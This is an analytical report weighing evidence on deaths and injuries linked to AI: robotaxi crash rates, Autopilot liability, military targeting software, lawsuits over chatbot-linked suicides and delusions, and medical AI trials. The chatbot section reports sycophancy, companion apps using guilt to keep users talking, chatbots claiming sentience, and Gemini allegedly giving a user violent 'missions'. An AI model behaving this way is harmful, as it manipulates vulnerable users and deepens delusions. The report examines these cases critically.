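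The harder objection is that the human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as well as people in old cars with poor safety equipment. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars change the status quo. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models. That mostly answers the point about old cars. Nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers, but they would need an injury rate below a fifth of the average to match Waymo's. The status quo is a reasonable comparison if robotaxis replace average drivers, but the benefit is probably smaller if they mainly replace careful taxi drivers.

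Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set them off fell by a similar amount, which suggests that empty seats explain little of the difference.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond these roads. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark also leaves out freeways, and none of these cities gets much snow. The human drivers are less closely matched to the cars than Quartz implies when it describes them as travelling identical routes over the same period. The traffic figures are annual averages, so the researchers couldn't adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night.

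In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, assuming that each of the 841 crashes its cars avoided would have injured at least one person. This is a reasonable estimate of the net effect, but some of the people hurt in Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes might not have been hurt if a human had been driving. For example, Atherton's incident list includes an allegation that two Waymo cars contributed to a bike-lane collision that injured a San Francisco cyclist.

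### How many miles it takes to show that deaths are rare

Waymo includes deaths in its serious-crash category but doesn't report them separately, because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far would be enough.

Suppose every mile carries the same small probability F of a death. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less and nobody has died, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

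n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − F) is very close to −F when F is tiny. Equivalently, if nobody has died in N miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/N. Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing a rate below that takes about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

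Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly at this threshold. With no deaths, the upper bound would be 3/271.3 million, or about 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles. But people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Few people would blame the Waymo, but a count that ignores fault has to include the death. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, which raises the bound to 1.75 and the required distance to about 435 million miles. With two, it becomes 6.3, which raises the distance to about 580 million miles.

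This doesn't suggest that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, because the upper bound is the highest rate that the data can't yet rule out, and the best estimate is lower. The result also depends on the benchmark. Using the national death rate, which was about 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, would reduce the required distance without a death to 250 million miles. The national rate also counts a death in a two-car collision against both cars' mileage, while a count of deaths in Waymo's crashes counts it against Waymo's mileage alone.

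The formula also assumes constant risk. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, and the company keeps adding cities, so even a perfect record would be weaker evidence about next year's cars than the calculation implies.

Measuring the death rate precisely takes far longer than showing that it is below a threshold. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which takes about 8.8 billion miles. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would need more than 40 years to drive 8.8 billion miles.

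Developers therefore rely partly on simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These scores are encouraging, but the simulations replay crashes that humans had, so they can't reveal a new kind of failure, such as driving off with a person trapped underneath.

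### Driver assistance and the question of who was driving

When a driverless taxi crashes, it is clear that the software was driving. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also steer and brake, but a human has to watch the road and take over when necessary. A crash can then result from the software's mistake, the driver's inattention, or a design that encouraged the driver to stop paying attention.

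NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars to add stronger warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall worked. In October 2025, the agency began another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes.

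These inquiries show a pattern of failure but not how often it occurs. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data from crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed, and only about 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. Comparing crashes per mile with and without Autopilot would also be misleading, because drivers have tended to use Autopilot on highways, where crashes per mile are lower anyway.

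Even for a single crash, it can be hard to know whether the system was on. Tuovinen mentions a suspicion that Tesla programmed its cars to switch Autopilot off just before a crash to shift the blame. NHTSA's reporting rules allow for this possibility by including any crash in which the system was active during the preceding 30 seconds. This is sensible for collecting reports, but it will also include some crashes that the driver alone caused. Sometimes the main evidence is the driver's word. Atherton lists a fatal crash in which a Tesla hit a Texas home and the driver reportedly said afterward that a driver-assistance mode had been on. A driver in that position has an obvious reason to say so.

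In the Benavides case, a federal jury divided responsibility for a crash in which a driver and Tesla's Autopilot shared control of the car. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

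The victims' lawyers relied partly on data about what the software had detected. A specialist had recovered the data from the car's computer after Tesla said it could not find the records. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the legal responsibility, which is not a measure of how much Autopilot contributed to the crash.

### Factory robots and humanoids

Robots killed workers long before they used AI. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified 41 deaths, most of them involving stationary machines. A conventional factory robot repeats a programmed movement and will hit anyone in the way, so factories put these robots behind fences. A robot that uses AI to identify objects can also hurt someone by misidentifying them. In South Korea in November 2023, a robot that handled boxes of peppers crushed a man who was inspecting it, reportedly because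 it failed to distinguish him from a box. A barrier or a proper shutdown would probably still have saved him.

More recent cases happened in public. Atherton lists a humanoid, probably a Unitree G1, that reportedly kicked a boy during a demonstration in Xinjiang in June 2026, and a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. The kick is harder to interpret than the crash, because demonstration robots often perform preset movements or follow a remote operator. If the kick was preset, the boy was in much the same position as a worker who stands too close to a robot inside a factory fence. In another entry, a US Navy unmanned vessel reportedly capsized a support boat in June 2025 after receiving a command by mistake, which shows that AI may contribute little when an autonomous machine does damage. None of these reports includes hours of operation,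 so we can't tell from them how dangerous such machines are compared with the alternatives.

### Software that recommends targets

Some military AI software analyses intelligence and recommends people or buildings to attack. A mistake at this stage can send a working bomb to the wrong house. Other military AI software only steers munitions towards a target, often in the last seconds of flight, and an error can make them miss it.

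The best-known reporting on AI systems that recommend targets is about Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was male. They also said the military knew from manually checking a sample that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, though the military did not attack everyone on the list.

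The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a database that ranks people by their links to militants could work as a list of recommendations if analysts rarely questioned it. How carefully they checked matters most, and only the military has the records that would show this.

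If the officers are right, AI produced names much faster than human analysts could. People still approved the strikes and set the limits on civilian deaths. The officers said the limit in the early weeks of the war was 15 or 20 civilians for a single junior militant. A policy like that would kill many civilians even if every identification were correct, so a more accurate model would have prevented only some of the harm.

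### Munitions that steer themselves

Tuovinen found only two possible exceptions to the pattern of humans deciding to attack. One is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government had "hunted down" retreating fighters in 2020 with weapons that included the Kargu-2. The panel added that the weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

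The panel described what the drones could do, but did not say that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself on any particular occasion, or that anyone had died in such an attack. Many news stories nevertheless presented the passage as a report of the first time a machine had chosen to kill a person. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks. The passage is good evidence that the weapon was in Libya, but weak evidence that it killed anyone autonomously. Tuovinen's other exception is Russia's use of the KUB-BLA drone in Ukraine.

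Ukrainian drones provide clearer evidence of the effect of autonomy. Radio jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone during the final approach. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the software tracks its image for the last few hundred metres, even if the signal disappears. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that terminal guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, but an effect of this size is plausible if jamming was the main reason strikes failed.

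Here a human still chooses the target. The software makes the attack more likely to succeed, so it contributes to the physical damage even when it makes no mistake. It also creates a new risk, because after the link fails the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view or the software locks on to the wrong object.

### Language models in the military operations of 2026

In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not say whether the military had used Claude in any particular operation. The report did not establish whether the model had only summarised documents or had a more direct role, such as recommending where to shoot.

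Officials have confirmed more about the use of AI in the war with Iran that began on 28 February. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that his forces were using several advanced AI tools to sort through large amounts of data, and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. His statement confirms that AI sped up the work before a strike, but it doesn't show how long the people making the decisions spent on each target, which is also missing from the evidence about Lavender.

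Atherton's list includes an allegation that an AI-enabled targeting system played a part in the US strike on an Iranian primary school on the first day of that war. The *New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had traced the strike to outdated targeting data. If so, the data could have misled a human analyst as easily as a model. To show that AI contributed, investigators would need to find out whether software proposed the target and whether officers working more slowly would have checked the old data.

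## Chatbots, suicide, delusion and violence

A chatbot can contribute to a death only by changing what somebody believes or decides. Investigators can work out what better software would have done in a car crash, but after a suicide they have to ask what the person would have done after a different conversation. Bereaved families began bringing that question to American courts in 2024. By December 2026 a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). As far as public reporting shows, no court had yet ruled that a chatbot caused anyone's death.

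### How a conversation can lead to an injury

Plaintiffs in many of the lawsuits blame *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than other people did. In its experiments, participants who discussed a personal dispute with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they trusted that model more. The study covered ordinary disputes rather than psychiatric crises, but the same tendency could be dangerous with a user who believes that his mother is spying on him.

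Long conversations increase the risk. A model writes each reply by processing the conversation so far, so a false belief that went unchallenged earlier is part of the input for the next answer. Safety training can also become less effective as the conversation grows. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

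*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses more than 390,000 messages from 19 people, most of whom reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages, and much more often in longer conversations. Longer conversations might encourage these claims, or the claims might keep users talking. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the study can describe how such conversations develop but not how common they are.

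Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a user who mentions suicide is at risk or writing fiction. A model playing a character normally stays in the story, and a novelist may have good reasons to want a scene about suicide. *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'* (Schoene and Canca, 2025) found that several models that had refused to discuss methods of self-harm discussed them once the researchers presented the request as academic or hypothetical.

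Many products also carry information from one conversation to the next. This memory could help a chatbot take account of a suicidal remark from the previous week, which OpenAI wants ChatGPT to do. It could also keep a delusion going or make the product feel like a partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that when users said goodbye to apps that offer simulated friends or lovers, roughly two-fifths of the replies used tactics such as guilt to keep the user talking.

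A chatbot that detects a crisis usually can't do much more than suggest a phone number, and it may misjudge how serious the crisis is. *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, 100 times each. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but they didn't reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk.

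Those were single questions, but the deaths in the lawsuits followed weeks or months of conversation. *DelusionEval* (2026), which presents a test for chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, argues for testing on long conversations that reflect how vulnerable people use chatbots, because existing collections of general chat logs don't capture such conversations.

### The main lawsuits

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers, who choose which messages to quote.

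Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. The company's app, Character.AI, lets users talk to invented characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability to go ahead, but rejected a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling didn't decide whether the chatbot had caused the death.

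Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling went. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats it as a decision that the chatbot was a product, while a Mondaq analysis written from a defence lawyer's point of view treats that question as still open. At this early stage, Conway accepted the app as a product only for claims about its design, not the ideas expressed in it. She also declined to hold, at that point, that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. Character Technologies and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the evidence.

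In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine claim that ChatGPT first helped him with homework and eventually encouraged his suicide in April 2025. OpenAI denies this. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company said his "misuse" of the product had caused or contributed to any harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts before he used it. Both accounts of the messages could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and give dangerous help in another.

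Raine's case is now part of the San Francisco group. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the deaths of five people, aged 16 to 48, among the first eight cases. In December 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product, which would be subject to stricter liability rules, or a service, as OpenAI maintains.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Lawyers for her estate and for his have filed separate suits claiming that ChatGPT fed his delusions. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, allowed both to continue. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether the chatbot caused the killing and whether it caused the suicide were not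 necessarily the same question. His ruling didn't decide either question. The lawyers for Soelberg's estate claim that the deaths wouldn't have happened without the chatbot. They also mention his divorce and his struggles with alcohol, which OpenAI could offer as other explanations.

The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died in October 2025, sued Google in March 2026. He claims that Gemini presented itself as a conscious being in love with his son, gave him violent "missions" and finally encouraged him to die so that the two could be together. On one mission, Gavalas allegedly armed himself with knives and drove more than 90 minutes to a storage facility near Miami airport to intercept a truck. His father's lawyers say the only reason he didn't carry out an attack was that no truck appeared. Google has said that Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line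 many times. No ruling on whose account is right had become public by December 2026.

Other suits concern violence against strangers. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, claims that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" in the accused man's messages or was never designed to recognise such a threat. OpenAI has responded that ChatGPT gave him factual information that was widely available online. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss the amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

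In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 because of violent content. It didn't tell the police because it judged that the material didn't show an imminent and credible risk, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She later opened a second account. According to Michigan Public (2026), victims' families claim that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI should have reported her. To judge the claim about reporting, a court would have to decide what the police would have done with a warning eight months before the attack.

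OpenAI argues that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). On 3 December a judge refused to keep most of the material about the conversations secret, so outsiders should be able to check some of the lawyers' claims.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products are safe. That may be easier to prove than a chatbot's role in a death, because a company can mislead parents about a risk whether or not the chatbot harmed a particular child.

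The private suits filed that week vary in strength. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, say he had no history of mental illness and died after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. They also say police named those conversations as a contributing factor, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If so, OpenAI would find it harder to blame something else, although families don't always know about a teenager's distress. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are recovering. James Gates claims that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had already dropped their case against her for lack of evidence.

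### Why cause is hard to prove

Plaintiffs have to show that a specific feature of a chatbot caused a specific harm. Companies will probably point to earlier mental illness, other pressures in the person's life and the user's own actions, according to the Mondaq analysis. Homeland Security Newswire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?* quotes John Wihbey, a professor of media and technology, who doubts that these suits will reshape the industry as the tobacco settlements did, partly because this kind of causation is hard to prove.

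California juries ask whether something was a *substantial factor* in the harm. It can be one of several causes, but it generally still has to pass the but-for test. Courts have also often treated a suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the legal connection between the death and anything another party did earlier.

Chat logs are unusually good evidence of what was said, for instance that a user asked whether to tell a parent and the chatbot discouraged it. They can't show what the user would have done after a better reply. A rise in the number of messages before a death also doesn't establish that the chatbot contributed to it, because a person in crisis may use a chatbot more often.

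The logs are most useful when someone acts on an idea that could only have come from the conversation. If the account of the trip to Miami airport is accurate, Gavalas probably would not have gone there without Gemini. That would be strong evidence that Gemini led to the trip, but weaker evidence that it led to his death, since he might have developed another delusion without it.

### Surveys, clinics and trials

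The most widely quoted population figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares equal about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01% of messages, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025).

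OpenAI made these estimates by defining categories of worrying conversation and using automated tools to search for them in real users' chats. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method could change the figures considerably. The tools didn't diagnose anyone, and the company didn't report what happened to the users afterwards.

The weekly share can't be converted into a yearly one either. If the same people appeared every week, the yearly share would still be 0.15%, but if different people appeared each week, it would be close to 8%. In American surveys, about 1.4% of adults report making a suicide plan in the past year. OpenAI's figure is therefore roughly what one might expect if many already distressed people use ChatGPT, and it isn't evidence that ChatGPT caused their distress.

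OpenAI also reported that clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from its updated GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, the older model that plaintiffs blame in many of the lawsuits. The company's automated tests use deliberately difficult cases, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that fewer users were hurt, though fewer bad answers should mean less harm.

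Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. They found 38 whose use of a chatbot might have made their condition worse, including some with delusions. The true number is probably higher, since chatbot use appears in a record only if the patient mentions it and a clinician writes it down. But some of the 38 might have got worse without using a chatbot.

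Trials have measured symptoms but not deaths, and some have found clear benefits. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) assigned 210 adults with mental health problems to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%, a much larger improvement than in the control group. However, staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, conditions very different from those of a teenager using a general chatbot alone.

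The evidence on general chatbots is less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than using no chatbot.

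Some users believe that a chatbot saved their life. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. As with the lawsuits, nobody knows what the students would have done without the app. The 30 reports deserve about as much weight as a similar number of plausible complaints.

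### What the base rate allows

The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. Suppose that 1.2 billion people use chatbots regularly, that their suicide rate matches the world average, and that chatbots have no effect on it. Each year the number of users who die by suicide would still be

1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000.

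That is nearly 300 a day. Many of these people would leave chat logs, and some of the logs would contain conversations about death, even if the chatbots had made no difference.

If chatbots raised the risk by 1%, they would cause 1,080 extra deaths a year, far more than all the lawsuits cover. If they lowered it by 1%, they would prevent as many, and none of the people saved would appear in a lawsuit. A few dozen cases could come to light either way, so case counts can't show whether there is an excess of deaths. National statistics don't settle the question either, because suicide rates can change by several per cent from one year to the next for other reasons.

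A better study would need a comparison group and a link to records of deaths or hospital visits. Companies often release new features to some users before others, so a company could give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users first. An independent body could then match both groups against official records. The study would need to follow about 17 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in suicides. Few organisations other than the largest chatbot companies could run a study that large. Hospital treatment for self-harm is much more common than suicide, so a study of that outcome could be much smaller.

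Such a trial would measure the effect of one safeguard, not of chatbots as a whole. To estimate the overall effect, researchers could compare the chatbot use of people who died with that of living people of similar age, diagnosis and history of suicidal thoughts. They would have to assume they had accounted for every important difference between the groups, including the severity of a crisis, which is difficult to measure. The safeguard trial avoids that assumption. It also comes closer to what the families have to prove, since they claim that a safer design would have prevented the death. Like the attributable share, however, its result could give only a probability for any one person.

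## Medical AI and what happened to patients

Researchers have begun to test medical AI tools in randomised trials, as is routine for new treatments. The results allow a comparison between one kind of system's scores on exam-style cases and the health of the patients it was meant to help. Some trials measure a process, such as whether a clinician wrote down the right diagnosis, while others measure whether patients got better. A tool can improve the process with no visible change in patients' health.

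### A model that outscored the doctors it was helping

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who used AI to make diagnoses. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis with a language model. In that trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors in internal, family and emergency medicine six difficult written cases. One group could use only the usual reference sources, while the other could also consult GPT-4. Experts marked the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

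The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, so the trial rules out a large benefit from access to the model but not a modest one. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

A hospital that bought GPT-4 because of its 92% score would have expected far more than this. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, held on to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they didn't test any of these explanations. The trial was also an exam. It measured how doctors worked through written cases that somebody had already organized, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

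### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns comments on them.

In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from mid-2024 in which clinicians had done so. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians changed nothing in 62%. The panel judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 records (7.8%). Some mistakes occurred because the model lacked local context. For instance, it misread "FGC", a local abbreviation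 for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

Clinicians wholly or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of those 115 cases. More than 500 records contained a risk in the clinician's own notes, and the tool reduced one in only 118 of them. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the bad advice. This makes common injuries unlikely, but 67 cases are too few to rule out rare ones. By the 3/N rule used for road deaths, zero injuries in 67 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

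Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically while the clinician fills in the record. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians must acknowledge a red one before continuing. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups across 39,849 visits in early 2025. Physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

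Those figures exclude the first month, when the reductions were 6% and 4% and could have been due to chance. That month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as colleagues who couldn't. Penda then fixed a fault that had slowed the tool, coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. GPT-4o was the underlying model throughout, so testing it alone could not have predicted the difference.

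This is good evidence of better notes and somewhat weaker evidence of better care. The raters saw only what clinicians had written, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more, so some of the "errors" it prevented may have been failures to record something the clinician did. Pairs of raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

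The evidence on patients' health was limited. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain that difference, and about 60% of patients didn't answer. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, possibly because they got the medicines they wanted.

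Korom and colleagues also describe two deaths, one in each group. In the group whose clinicians couldn't see the tool's warnings, a young adult died after going to a clinic with chest pain. The tool had been running silently and had raised several red alerts. In the AI group, an infant with low blood oxygen died during the first month. The tool had recommended oxygen, but red alerts weren't reliably visible at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Reviewers thought correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths.

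### The trial that measured patients' health

A formal trial followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Unlike the physicians' ratings, the trial's main outcome measured patients' health. It was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that hadn't cleared up.

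Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure applies only to the adjusted odds, and the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

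The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. Correcting for this is sensible, but the benefit appears only after the correction and could still be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the tool kept patients well.

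The process measures improved again. Reviewers who examined 2,000 records were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group. This didn't produce a clear gain in health, partly because 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, so there was little for it to prevent. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the tool prevented more than a third of the failures. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That is roughly enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8%.

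The 14-day limit could also hide benefits. One of Penda's clinical officers, Vyonne Njeri, described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a sound that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. She says she would otherwise have sent him home. If so, the tool may have helped him greatly, but a count of treatment failures over the next two weeks might well have missed that benefit.

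The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues point out that the trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare injuries. A panel that checked 1,000 of the red alerts rated about 4% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians could reject the advice in every case. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home have no clinician to check the advice, so the Kenyan safety record doesn't apply to them.

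### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest trial of medical AI used much narrower software. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 participants to either this standard double reading or reading with AI support. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

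Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 participants, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, an increase of 29% that chance is unlikely to explain. Their reading workload fell by 44%. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 participants, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the radiologists don't seem to have found more cancers merely by calling back many more healthy women.

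Workload and, strictly speaking, detection are process measures. A woman benefits from an earlier diagnosis only if it leads to better or gentler treatment. The researchers therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which cause symptoms between a clear screening result and the next appointment. A system that missed dangerous tumours would lead to more interval cancers. These make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and have a relatively poor prognosis, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

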